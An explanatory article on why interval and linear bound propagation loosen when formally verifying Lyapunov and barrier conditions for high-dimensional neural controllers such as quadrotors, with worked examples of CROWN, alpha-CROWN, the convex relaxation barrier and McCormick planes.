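# Why bound propagation loosens when verifying high-dimensional neural controllers, and what tighter bounds achieve

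## What must be proved about a neural controller, and what do bounds have to do with it?

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a machine. Many times a second, it receives the machine's state, such as position, tilt and speed, and sends commands to the motors. Engineers train these networks largely in simulation, where they often perform very well, but that is no guarantee. For a drone flying near people, an engineer would like a proof that, from every starting state in a stated range, the drone settles where it should or never enters a forbidden region. Computing such proofs is called formal verification.

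One family of methods computes a provable upper bound on a certain function over a region of states. If the bound is below zero, the proof is complete. The method that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which pushes ranges of values through a calculation one operation at a time. It works well for machines with two state variables but poorly for machines with twelve, because its bounds are overestimates and the overestimation does more harm with each added variable.

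### The closed loop

The state x is a list of n numbers that describes the system at an instant, and n is the state dimension. The controller π computes an input u = π(x) from the state, the state and input determine how the system moves, and the controller then reads the new state. Control engineers call this cycle a closed loop. In discrete time, the loop is a map from one state to the next, x_{t+1} = g(x_t). In continuous time, it is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), which gives the state's rate of change. Both g and f include the controller.

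The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is the standard hard case. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, work with two versions of it. The planar one moves in a vertical plane and has six states: horizontal position p, height q, tilt θ, and the speed of each. Two thrusts u₁ and u₂ drive it:

p̈ = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ / m

q̈ = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ / m − 9.81

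θ̈ = (u₁ − u₂) l / I

Here m is the mass, l the arm length and I the moment of inertia. The full model has twelve states (three positions, three angles, and a velocity for each of the six) and four thrusts. Its equations are also more complicated, because total thrust is multiplied by products of up to three sines and cosines, the formulas for the angle rates contain a tangent and a division by a cosine, and the angular velocities are multiplied together.

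The networks are tiny, so their size is not what makes these proofs hard. For example, *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) stabilises the planar quadrotor with a controller of two layers of eight neurons each.

Before any proof can start, the controller must command exactly the thrust that keeps the drone at the target state x*, say a level hover. Yang and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the network's output at x* and adding the correct input. Without this step, a controller can command the wrong input at the target. Li and colleagues tested controllers that another group had released and found one, for a simple two-state system, that commanded 0.3733 at the target when the correct value was 0. The target was therefore not a resting point, and a guarantee of convergence to it was meaningless.

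### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

The region of attraction of x* is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to x*. The practical aim is to prove that some subset, as large as possible, lies inside it. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, published in 1892, does this without following a single trajectory. It rests on a function V that behaves like energy: zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and falling as the system moves. In discrete time, falling means

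V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0

for every x in the region other than x* itself. Verifiers often check the slightly stronger V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for a small positive κ, so that V loses at least a fixed fraction at each step. Positivity usually needs no checking, since the designer can choose a form of V, such as a positive definite quadratic, that is positive away from x* whatever the training does. The decrease is the part that takes work.

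In continuous time there is no next state to feed into V. The physics gives only f(x), the velocity at this instant, so the quantity of interest is the rate at which V changes along the motion. By the chain rule that rate is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity, and the condition becomes

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0.

The left side is a sum of n products, one per state variable. Each product is the sensitivity of V to that variable times the variable's rate of change. The sum is called the Jacobian-vector product here. When V is a network, its gradient is computed by working backwards through the network, and a verifier has to bound that computation as well. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which is built on bound propagation, does so by attaching a gradient node to each operation of the original network, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

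Working in discrete time throughout avoids the gradient, but the proof then covers only the states at each time step. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) argue that discrete time is the realistic setting because a learned controller needs time to compute each command. They convert their continuous benchmarks with a step of 0.05 seconds. The continuous condition is still attractive because a proof for the converted model leaves out what happens between steps.

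Safety calls for a different certificate. A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the states that count as safe, and the condition is

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some positive α. Deep inside the safe set, where h is large, h may fall. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so no trajectory gets out. Nothing follows about convergence, and a drone that circles forever inside the safe set satisfies the condition perfectly well. The same gradient-times-dynamics product appears, with the inequality reversed.

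### Why samples do not prove it, and a bound does

Each of these conditions must hold over a continuum of states, but testing covers only finitely many. For the twelve-state quadrotor, Li and colleagues sampled more than a million trajectories from the region they had estimated, and every one converged. Yet they could often still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition by running a projected gradient search (which looks for counterexamples by following the slope of the violation) for longer and from more starting points. A trajectory can converge even if V rises for a moment on the way, so the million trajectories are decent evidence that the drone converges but much weaker evidence that V meets the Lyapunov condition. A short search that finds no violation is also weak evidence, since a longer one might find one.

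Samples become a proof once we can limit how much the function changes between them, and that limit is itself a bound. Let F(x) = V(g(x)) − V(x), and let B be a box, a region in which each state variable ranges over its own interval. Suppose a program returns a number U such that F(x) ≤ U for every x in B. Then U is a sound upper bound on F over B. If U is below zero, F is below zero at all of the infinitely many states in B.

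U is usually larger than the true maximum of F. The difference, called slack, is harmless unless it pushes U past zero. A one-variable version of an example from Yang and colleagues shows how easily that happens. Let the closed loop be x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t and let V(x) = x². Then F(x) = 0.81x² − x² = −0.19x², which is negative everywhere except at zero, so the system is stable. On the interval from 0.5 to 1, the true maximum of F is −0.0475. A program that bounds the two terms separately takes the largest value of 0.81x², which is 0.81, subtracts the smallest value of x², which is 0.25, and gets U = 0.56. This bound is sound but too loose to prove that F is negative, so the program has to return "unknown" for a true statement.

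The usual remedy is to split the box into smaller cells and bound each one. On the cell from 0.95 to 1, the same crude method gives 0.81 − 0.9025 = −0.0925, which is negative, so the proof succeeds on that cell. The method works on a cell from a to b only if a is more than nine tenths of b. Even with a single state variable, covering 0.01 to 1 therefore takes 44 cells, while an exact bound would need only one.

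However, no number of cells is enough to verify the condition at x = 0, because F is exactly zero there, which leaves no room for slack in the bound. Real verifiers have the same problem at x*, so they exclude a small neighbourhood around it. This weakens the theorem slightly. Wu and colleagues prove that the state reaches a small ball around the target, and that shrinking the ball makes the eventual distance from the target as small as one likes.

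A verifier of this kind therefore has three possible answers. "Verified" means that the bounds settled every cell, and "falsified" means that the program found an actual counterexample. "Unknown" means that time ran out before either happened, so the engineer can't tell from it whether the controller is bad or the bounds are loose.

### From a level set to a box

In Lyapunov's method, a decrease of V over some region proves nothing if the system can leave the region, so the region has to be forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts inside stays inside. The natural candidates are the sets where V lies below some level ρ, because V cannot rise above ρ while it is decreasing. But these sets have curved boundaries that depend on the network, and α,β-CROWN takes only boxes as input.

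Earlier work dealt with this by requiring V to decrease over an entire box B, then taking the largest level set that fits inside. Yang and colleagues rightly object that this requirement is too strict. Their box for the planar quadrotor includes tilts of up to 90 degrees and speeds of up to 4 in each direction, and there is no guarantee that the drone can recover from every corner. If some corner state does not lead back to hover, no valid V can satisfy the condition over the whole box. When they trained under the old requirement, gradient search always found counterexamples.

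Their replacement is an either-or condition. For every x in B, at least one of these must hold:

- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) lies in B;
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

This condition suffices because any state x in the box with V(x) < ρ fails the second alternative and so must satisfy the first. The next state is therefore in the box, and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), which is also below ρ. The same argument applies to every later state, so V shrinks towards zero. This proves that the part of the box where V < ρ lies in the region of attraction, and states outside that part no longer matter.

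The proven set can also be larger than before, since it may now reach the walls of the box. Take the system x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t in two variables, with V the squared distance from the origin and B the square from −1 to 1. The old method certifies the disc inside the square, about 79 percent of the area, and the new one certifies the whole square. With six variables, the ball would fill only about 8 percent of its box.

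The program can finish a cell as soon as it shows either that V falls throughout the cell or that V is at least ρ throughout it, so it eliminates large parts of the box early. However, it now needs tight bounds on V as well as on the change in V, and a cell where V is below ρ in some places and above it in others may need several splits before one of the two conditions can be shown throughout each piece.

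In continuous time, there is no next state to test for membership of the box, so the proof needs one more check. Li and colleagues use two levels, c₁ < c₂. At each state in the box, either ∇V(x)·f(x) is negative, V(x) is above c₂, or V(x) is below c₁. The last case exempts the troublesome states near the target. The extra check is that the velocity points inward on the walls of the box wherever V is at most c₂. Every trajectory that starts in the box with V below c₂ then enters the set where V is below c₁ in finite time and stays there. A barrier condition has the same either-or form, in which the inequality holds or h(x) < 0 and the state is already unsafe.

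### Other ways to prove the same thing

Satisfiability solvers were applied to this problem before bound propagation. Engineers give the solver the negation of the condition, "there is a state in this region where V fails to fall", and the solver either finds such a state or shows that none exists. The usual choice for continuous-time systems has been dReal, which accepts sines and other nonlinear functions directly. It has difficulty with long, nested formulas, and here the controller, dynamics and V are nested inside one another. A general-purpose solver also makes little use of a network's layered structure. When Wu and colleagues swapped dReal into their own training method, the run on the four-state cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) exceeded its two-hour limit. Li and colleagues also got no answer from dReal on a cart-pole.

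Mixed-integer programming can encode a ReLU network exactly because each ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, has only two modes. For each neuron, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 records which mode is active. Everything else about the network is linear, and an optimiser searches over the combinations of modes. This exact encoding does not cover networks with smooth activations. A drone's dynamics contain sines and products, which are not piecewise linear, so Wu and colleagues enclose them between linear lower and upper bounds and cut the region into pieces to keep the enclosure close. The encoding also requires a valid range for each neuron's input, which they obtain by interval bound propagation, so the proof still depends on bounds.

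A sound method can still yield a wrong claim. Wu and colleagues reported a verified controller for PVTOL, a six-state model of a drone in a vertical plane. Yang and colleagues later found a mix-up between a maximum and a minimum in the code that defined the region. As a result, the verification had skipped every state in which any one variable was within 0.1 of zero. Those states work out to nearly half the region's volume. With the error fixed, training no longer succeeded on PVTOL.

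Sum-of-squares programming is an older method that proves a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares of other polynomials. Convex optimisation can search for such a form, and extra multiplier polynomials can restrict the condition to a level set directly, without the box device. But the method requires everything to be polynomial, which rules out neural controllers with ordinary activation functions. It also rules out an example from Yang and colleagues, a drone that measures its height by lidar, where each reading is the height divided by the cosine of an angle and cut off at five metres.

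Much of this criticism comes from people who develop α,β-CROWN, so it deserves some discount, although Wu and colleagues, who favour mixed-integer programming, report the same difficulty with dReal. Bound propagation also has advantages that don't depend on its rivals' failures. It applies to any function built from operations with known simple bounds, which already include ReLU, tanh, sine, multiplication and division. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The cells are independent, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once, according to the Li and colleagues tutorial. This speed makes fairly loose bounds in each cell tolerable, provided that splitting removes the slack before the number of cells becomes unmanageable.

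## How do interval and linear bounds work, and what does each lose?

Interval bound propagation, the crude method that gave an upper bound of 0.56 for a function that never exceeds −0.0475, carries a lower and an upper number for each quantity through the calculation. Linear bound propagation instead carries two linear functions of the state, one below the quantity and one above it. This takes more computation but usually loses far less, because contributions from the same state variable can still cancel. Linear bounds also have some slack, because a straight line can't match a curve or a kink exactly.

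### Interval propagation

It is convenient to write each interval as a centre plus or minus a radius. For a box of states, let m be the vector of centres and r the vector of radii. A neural network alternates between linear layers and activations, and the algorithm has a rule for each:

- For a linear layer Wx + b, the new centre is Wm + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W.
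- For an activation σ that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh, the new interval runs from σ(l) to σ(u), where l and u are the old endpoints.

The dynamics need a few more rules of the same kind. For example, a sine rises and falls, so the algorithm also has to check for peaks and troughs inside the interval.

If y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the interval for y has centre 0 and radius 3 + 2 = 5. The rule uses absolute values because y is largest when x₁ is at its maximum and x₂ is at its minimum. y reaches 5 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, so the interval for this one output is exact.

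Slack appears when a layer combines several outputs of the previous layer. Those outputs all come from the same state, so they can't vary independently, but the algorithm keeps only a separate interval for each. Together, the intervals describe a box that includes combinations of values no state produces, and the next layer's bound has to allow for those too. This slack, called dependency loss, starts at the second linear layer because intervals are exact at the first, as LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, which describes a C++ implementation of these methods.

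Interval bounds can be too loose to verify even a very small network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a two-layer network with two inputs between −1 and 1, where the property to prove is that one output always exceeds the other. The property holds because the true maximum of the lower output minus the higher one is −0.3. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.6 on this difference, which can't prove the property because it is above zero.

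The bound of 0.56 was too high for the same reason. This loss can affect every discrete-time Lyapunov condition, because V at the next state and V at the current state both depend on the same x.

### Dependency loss grows with dimension

For two consecutive linear layers, W₁ and then W₂, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r, while the interval radius is |W₂||W₁|r. In the product W₂W₁, an input's positive contribution to an output through one neuron can cancel its negative contribution through another. The interval bound takes absolute values before multiplying, so it loses this cancellation.

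A Hadamard matrix gives an extreme case. Its entries are all 1 or −1, and its rows are perpendicular. Such n × n matrices exist for n = 2, 4, 8 and 12, among other sizes. Dividing one by √n gives a matrix Q that preserves lengths and whose inverse is its transpose Qᵀ. Applying Qᵀ and then Q to a box of radius r in every variable returns every state to where it started, so the true radius is still r.

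Interval arithmetic enlarges the radius by a factor of n × 1/√n = √n at each multiplication, because every row of |Q| has n entries of 1/√n. After both multiplications the interval radius is nr, even though the two cancel and the true radius is still r. For a quadrotor's 12 state variables, the interval radius is 12r, and the final box has nearly nine trillion times the volume of the true one.

With two variables, Qᵀ tilts a square by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright square that contains the tilted one is √2 times as wide. Q then tilts this larger square back, and enclosing it again multiplies the width by another √2. In 12 dimensions, each enclosure multiplies the width by about 3.5 instead of 1.4.

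No length-preserving matrix gives wider intervals than a Hadamard matrix, but typical ones are not much better. For a matrix drawn at random from all those that preserve lengths, a theorem by Mao and colleagues gives an average interval radius of (1 + 22/π)r, or about 8r, when n = 12. This average grows linearly with n, as the radius does for a Hadamard matrix.

Linear bounds are exact in all of these cases. They keep the output as an expression in x and multiply the matrices before applying any ranges. The product QQᵀ is the identity, so the bound is x, with radius r.

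### Width, depth and training

The state dimension is only one source of this loss, since a network's hidden layers also mix quantities together. Mao and colleagues define the tightness of interval bounds as the true radius divided by the interval radius, so 1 means exact and values near 0 mean very loose. They then work out how tightness depends on the shape of a network with random Gaussian weights and no activations. For two layers with d neurons between them, the ratio of the expected radii is

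τ(d) = √π Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to fractions. This is close to √(π/2d) when d is large, so tightness falls as one over the square root of the width. At d = 8, the width of some of the controllers described earlier, the formula gives 0.43. At d = 500, it gives 0.056.

Depth loosens the bounds more. For L layers, tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is the narrowest hidden width, so six layers of width 8 have a tightness below 0.08. Even small controllers are affected, because a Lyapunov condition chains the controller, the dynamics and V into a calculation deeper than any one of them. Making all the weights smaller does not help, because the true radius and the interval radius shrink together.

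The theory leaves out activations, but Mao and colleagues measured the same trends in ReLU networks, where tightness fell gradually with width and exponentially with depth. Tightness also depends heavily on training. A four-layer image classifier trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) had a tightness of 0.001, so its interval bounds were about a thousand times too wide. When they trained the same architecture to keep its interval bounds small, tightness rose to 0.80, but accuracy fell from 81 to 63 percent.

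A constraint on signs plausibly explains the drop in accuracy. For two linear layers, interval bounds are exact only if, for each pair of input and output, the contributions along all paths between them have the same sign. When no weight or entry of the product is zero, the designer can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d-by-d product, which is 23 of 144 for d = 12. A network under this constraint can represent far fewer functions. The same algebra applies to drone controllers, but the factor of a thousand does not carry over, because image classifiers are much larger.

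### CROWN's backward pass

The best-known algorithm for linear bounds is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They designed it to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. Another group developed an equivalent method called DeepPoly.

CROWN begins by enclosing each activation between two straight lines. Let z be the input to a ReLU neuron, with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z, and if u ≤ 0, it is exactly 0. In both cases, the neuron is stable and loses nothing. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN uses

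αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Smooth activations need slightly more work. The tanh curve bends downwards for positive z, so on a positive interval the line through the two endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On a negative interval, the tangent lies below the curve and the line through the endpoints lies above it. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve on its positive side, and the lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve on its negative side. CROWN finds each point of contact by binary search. A similar method works for sines, but a product of two varying quantities needs planes instead of lines.

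The algorithm then works backwards from the output. Suppose the output is F = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, where each h is the output of an activation in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound on F, CROWN replaces each h with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

The result is a linear expression in the inputs of those activations. Each of these inputs is itself a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes again, this time exactly, and collects the terms. Contributions with opposite signs cancel at this point. The process repeats layer by layer until only the state is left:

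F(x) ≤ a·x + b for every x in the box.

The right side reaches its maximum over the box when each variable is at whichever end of its interval makes its term largest, so the maximum is a·m + b + Σ|aᵢ|rᵢ. If all the radii equal r, the sum is r times the 1-norm of a (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). The same steps with the lines swapped give a lower bound on F, except that the final step takes the minimum over the box, which subtracts the sum instead of adding it.

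This description assumed that l and u were already available for every neuron. To find them, CROWN treats each neuron in turn as the output of a smaller network and runs the backward pass from there. A single pass takes little computation, but a full calculation needs passes from every layer, so the total computation for m layers of n neurons grows as m²n³. LeCates and Wu reduce it by computing the faster interval bounds first, then running the backward pass only for neurons that those bounds leave unstable. The running time is modest in any case. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

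### Choosing the slopes

A one-neuron example shows all of this at work and also shows why α matters. Let a = x₁ + x₂, with both variables between −1 and 1, and let

f = ReLU(a) − a/2.

The function f = ReLU(a) − a/2 equals |a|/2, so its true range is 0 to 1. Interval propagation first bounds a between −2 and 2, so ReLU(a) lies between 0 and 2 and −a/2 lies between −1 and 1. Adding these bounds gives a range for f of −1 to 3, which is four times as wide as the true range.

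With l = −2 and u = 2, the linear upper bound on ReLU(a) is a/2 + 1. Subtracting a/2 gives f ≤ 1, which is exact. For the lower bound, ReLU(a) ≥ αa gives f ≥ (α − ½)(x₁ + x₂), whose minimum over the square is −2|α − ½|. This minimum is −1 when α is 0 or 1. When α = ½ it is 0, and the linear bounds match the true range.

CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, though, that area is 2 for every α from 0 to 1, so it gives no reason to prefer ½, and CROWN's choice of α = 1 gives the worst possible bound. The best line for a neuron depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output, which a rule based only on l and u can't take into account.

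An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, which would produce the exact bound in this example. But on the larger image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN's rule proved robustness to changes between 19 and 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin could.

The remedy is to search for the slopes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the α of every unstable neuron as an adjustable parameter, and the resulting method is known as α-CROWN. For a lower bound, it looks for the slopes that make the minimum of the linear function over the box as large as possible:

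max over α of ( min over x in the box of L(x, α) ).

The inner minimum has the formula given above, so a program can compute its gradient with respect to α, take a step in that direction and move any α that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. In the example, the gradient at α = 1 points towards smaller α, and the search moves to ½. In a large network, the search may not find the best slopes, which makes the bound looser than it could be. The bound is still sound for every α between 0 and 1, so the program can stop at any step and use the current bound.

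Upper bounds benefit too, even though the upper line of a ReLU has no slope to choose, because a lower line enters the upper bound on F wherever a neuron has a negative coefficient. LeCates and Wu therefore keep separate slopes for the two bounds. Better slopes in early layers also narrow the ranges from l to u of later neurons, which brings the later lines closer to their activations.

Before α-CROWN, verifiers usually got tight bounds by solving a linear program for each subproblem. Xu and colleagues compared that approach with α-CROWN on image classifiers, splitting unstable neurons into their two modes whenever a bound was inconclusive. On the easiest set of problems, the fastest verifier based on linear programs examined 269 subproblems on average and took 207 seconds, while their α-CROWN verifier examined 2,589 and took 12 seconds. A rival method that also ran on a graphics processor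 without linear programs took 16 seconds, so most of the speedup probably came from dropping the linear programs rather than from α-CROWN itself.

α-CROWN has since become standard. According to LeCates and Wu, it underlies the top two tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. They also point out that tools of this kind calculate with rounded numbers, so strictly speaking, their bounds are sound only up to rounding error.

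### What straight lines still lose

The upper line of an unstable ReLU is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). For a neuron whose input ranges from −R to R, this gap is R/2. The lower line's greatest gap depends on its slope α. It equals the upper line's greatest gap when the two lines are parallel and is up to twice as large under CROWN's rule.

A gap between the line and the ReLU does not always loosen the final bound. In the example above, the upper line is 1 too high at a = 0, but the upper bound on f is still exact because f reaches its maximum at the corners of the square where a = 2 or a = −2, and the line touches the ReLU at both values. The bound is loose when there is no single state at which the line touches the ReLU for every neuron that affects the bound.

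Two neurons are enough for that. Let

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the same square. The true maximum is 2. Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. They add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3. The first neuron's line touches its ReLU at the top end only when x₂ = 1, and the second's only when x₂ = −1. Slope optimisation can't help, because both coefficients are positive and the bound uses only upper lines, which are already as low as a straight line can be.

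The same construction gives looser bounds in higher dimensions. Suppose there are 12 variables between −1 and 1 and 12 neurons. The weights of neuron i are row i of a 12-by-12 Hadamard matrix, with signs arranged so that x₁ has weight 1 in every neuron. Each neuron's input then ranges from −12 to 12, and intervals give an upper bound of 144 for the sum of the 12 outputs. CROWN bounds each output above by half the neuron's input plus 6. When it adds these bounds, every variable except x₁ cancels, leaving 6x₁ + 72, which is at most 78.

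The true maximum is below 27. A Hadamard matrix of this size multiplies the length of every vector by √12, and a state in this box has length at most √12, so the vector of 12 neuron inputs has length at most 12. The absolute values of these inputs therefore sum to at most 12√12, about 41.6. Since ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|, the sum of the outputs is at most 6 + 20.8 = 26.8. The linear bound is at least 2.9 times the true maximum, up from 1.5 times with two variables.

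Over a box, a neuron's input range has radius Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on input i and rᵢ is that input's radius, so each additional input with a non-zero weight widens the range. If all inputs have the same radius, the range's width is proportional to the 1-norm of the weights. For a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over n inputs, the 1-norm is √n, or about 1.4 for two inputs and 3.5 for twelve. The range is exact, because some corner of the box reaches each end. But different neurons reach their extremes at different corners, and bounding each neuron with its own lines allows all those extremes to occur at once. A wider range is also more likely to contain zero, which makes more neurons unstable. Training may limit these effects by producing small weights or neurons that depend on only a few variables.

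The bounds loosen with depth. A later neuron's l and u come from bounds that are already loose, so its lines are further apart than necessary, which widens the ranges in the next layer.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much of this slack the whole approach could remove at best. For a single unstable ReLU, the tightest convex region around the graph is a triangle, bounded by the upper line and the lines of slope 0 and slope 1 through the origin. CROWN has to choose one lower line for each neuron in a given pass, but a linear program can use all three sides at once. They proved that no method that encloses each activation separately can give tighter bounds than this program, if the program also computes the ranges l and u of all the earlier neurons. They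 also proved that a family of methods based on dual optimisation, which seemed to avoid the relaxation, has the same limit.

Computing the limit took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For one small classifier of handwritten digits, running an exact solver with a time limit established that between 16 and 34 percent of the test images were open to attack or already misclassified. A quick method similar to CROWN could guarantee only that this figure was at most 71 percent. The optimal linear program lowered that bound to 62 percent, so most of the gap remained. The g example shows the same limitation, because the optimal program also returns 3 when the true maximum is 2.

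The barrier's effect depends heavily on how the network was trained. It was small for a network that Salman and colleagues trained with linear bounds in the loss, where the exact answer was 14.5 percent, the optimal program gave 17.2 percent and the quick method gave 18.3 percent.

α-CROWN is still subject to the barrier because it encloses each neuron separately. Xu and colleagues show that it can produce tighter bounds than a linear program, but the program in that comparison used fixed ranges for the intermediate neurons, computed with unoptimised slopes. α-CROWN's advantage came from narrowing those ranges. When the researchers gave the program the narrower ranges, its bounds became slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

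Other methods have passed the barrier. One approach bounds a neuron in terms of the separate variables that feed it, not just their weighted sum. On the square in the g example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. These bounds sum to 2, the true maximum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter single-neuron relaxations and reports a fast propagation algorithm that beats the strongest method the barrier allows. The barrier also doesn't apply to semidefinite programs, which account for how the neurons in a layer vary together.

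Control verifiers mostly rely on splitting the state space into cells, which also overcomes the barrier. In a small enough cell, most neurons are stable and their linear bounds are exact. For a neural controller, the barrier therefore limits what one pass can prove about one cell, and verifiers that stay within that limit need more cells.

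## Why is a gradient multiplied by the dynamics so hard to bound?

The linear bounds on a ReLU or tanh depend on the range of one quantity, the neuron's input. In continuous time, the Lyapunov condition ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 also contains products of two quantities that both vary with the state. The best linear bounds on such a product leave a gap proportional to the product of the two ranges. They also treat the factors as independent, although both depend on the same state, which can hide a cancellation that makes the condition true.

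### The gradient as a chain of matrices

Let V be a network with two hidden layers, where w is a row of output weights:

V(x) = w σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂).

By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇V(x) = w D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices whose entries are the activation's slope, σ′, at each neuron's input. The weight matrices are fixed after training, so the gradient varies with the state only through D₁ and D₂.

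For a ReLU the slope is 0 or 1, and a stable neuron has the same slope throughout a cell. If every neuron is stable, the gradient is constant there, which makes ReLU networks convenient. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that earlier branch-and-bound verifiers for neural barrier functions accepted only ReLU networks. But a ReLU network has kinks, where its gradient jumps. Vertovec and colleagues use tanh in their experiments because it consistently gave them the largest safe sets. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which varies with the input.

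To bound the gradient, a verifier needs it as a computation graph, in which each node is one elementary operation. α,β-CROWN builds this graph with gradient nodes, working back from V's output. The gradient node for a linear layer multiplies the gradient so far by the weight matrix. The one for an activation multiplies it by σ′(y), where y is the neuron's input, which is already in the original graph. The code in Li and colleagues' tutorial then multiplies the gradient by the velocity, entry by entry, and sums the results. CROWN's backward pass then runs over the extended graph as usual.

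*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) applied linear bounds in this way to the matrix of a network's derivatives, one row at a time, to bound how fast the outputs can change. A certificate has a single output, so its matrix has only one row.

When we multiply out the gradient w D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ from left to right, the first products of varying quantities appear at D₁. Each entry of w D₂ is a fixed weight times one slope, and multiplying by W₂ gives weighted sums of these slopes. D₁ then multiplies each sum by another slope, which gives one product for each neuron in the first layer. W₁ adds none. In general, every hidden layer except the last contributes as many products as it has neurons.

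Li and colleagues trained controllers with Zubov sampling and a V that has a sigmoid on its output, which keeps V between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope adds another varying factor at the start of the chain, so the last hidden layer also contributes products. With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the gradient contains 64 products without the sigmoid and 128 with it.

The sum ∇V(x)·f(x) then adds n more products, one for each state variable. The dynamics may contain others. In the planar quadrotor, for example, the controller computes the total thrust from the state, and that thrust multiplies sin θ and cos θ. A control barrier function, which requires only that some allowed input keeps the system safe, adds as many as n more products for each control input.

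The products are also nested. The bounds on a product in one layer determine the range of a factor in the next, so slack from layers near the output widens the ranges in every layer processed after them. Vertovec and colleagues work backward from the output to the state. At each layer, they write the slopes as linear functions of that layer's inputs, combine them with the bounds from the layers already processed, and relax the products.

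### The McCormick planes

Suppose p lies between l_p and u_p, and q lies between l_q and u_q. Then u_p − p and q − l_q are both non-negative, and so is their product:

(u_p − p)(q − l_q) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

pq ≤ l_q p + u_p q − u_p l_q.

The right side is linear in p and q, so it is a plane that lies above the product everywhere in the rectangle. Starting from (p − l_p)(u_q − q) ≥ 0 gives a second upper plane:

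pq ≤ u_q p + l_p q − l_p u_q.

The other two pairings, (p − l_p)(q − l_q) and (u_p − p)(u_q − q), give two lower planes. Garth McCormick published this construction in 1976, and it is standard in global optimisation.

Any weighted average of the two upper planes is also a valid upper bound, so the weight η is a free parameter, like the slope α of a ReLU's lower line. Vertovec and colleagues set η to ½ in all their experiments, but they note that gradient descent could optimise it, as it does the slopes in α-CROWN.

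The gap between the first plane and the product is exactly (u_p − p)(q − l_q), the quantity the derivation started from. It is zero on two edges of the rectangle. At the centre, each bracket equals the radius of its range, r_p or r_q, which is half the width. The gap there is therefore r_p r_q, or one quarter of the product of the two widths. All four planes have this same gap at the centre, and no choice of η changes it.

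The gap is zero if either factor is constant, so multiplying by a fixed weight matrix adds no gap. Halving both ranges shrinks the gap to a quarter.

The four planes are the tightest possible linear bounds when p and q can take any pair of values in the rectangle. *Convexification of bilinear terms over network polytopes* (2023) restates the standard result that these planes enclose exactly the convex hull of the product's graph, the smallest convex region that contains it. It adds that the planes are often weak when the variables are restricted to a more complicated set. The convex hull can be much smaller if the possible pairs fill only part of the rectangle. Müller, Serrano and Gleixner (2019) build on the same observation in *Using two-dimensional Projections for Stronger Separation and Propagation of Bilinear Terms*.

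Both factors of every product in ∇V(x)·f(x) depend on the state, so the pairs of values they can take usually fill only part of the rectangle formed by their separate ranges. For the system ẋ = −x with V = ½x², the rate of change of V is x · (−x) = −x², which is never above 0. When x is between −1 and 1, each factor also ranges from −1 to 1, and the averaged upper plane gives a bound of 1. The product could equal 1 only if the factors were both 1 or both −1, but one factor is always the negative of the other.

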